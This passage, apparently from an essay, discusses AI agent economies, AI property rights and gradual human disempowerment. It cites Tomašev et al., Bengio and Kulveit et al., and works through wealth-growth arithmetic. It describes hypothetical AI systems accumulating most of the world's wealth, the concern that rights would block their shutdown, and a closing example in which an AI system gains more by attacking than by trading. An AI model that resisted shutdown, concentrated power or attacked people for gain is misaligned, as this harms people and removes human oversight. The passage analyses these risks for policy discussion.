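In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect agents to start trading with each other on a large scale whether or not anyone plans it, and would rather people designed the markets in advance. One proposal is to give every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency and let the agents bid for scarce resources such as computing time. They also discuss how far to separate such markets from the human economy, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. Because the agents act for people, this design doesn't require AI systems to own anything. Equal budgets wouldn't guarantee equal results, because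 some users' agents would bargain better than others'.

Critics worry about what AI systems would do with property. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told The Guardian in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would be a mistake, because people must be able to shut them down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any attack. Companies and governments pay attention to people partly because they need people's work and taxes, and that need would shrink as AI systems took over more of the economy.

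Property rights could speed this up. If AI systems started with 1% of all wealth and theirs grew by 10% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of it after about 70 years. At 30% a year, it would take about 20 years, and neither case would require theft. An AI system also doesn't have to die or divide its wealth among heirs, so it resembles a family with a β of 1 in Borgerhoff Mulder's equation, whose past gains never fade.

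Governments could tax or cap AI systems' wealth, but this would weaken Salib and Goldstein's case for peace. In the example, if a cap reduced trade's gain per step from 1 to 0.4, trade would be worth 40 in total, less than the 50 the system could gain by attacking.
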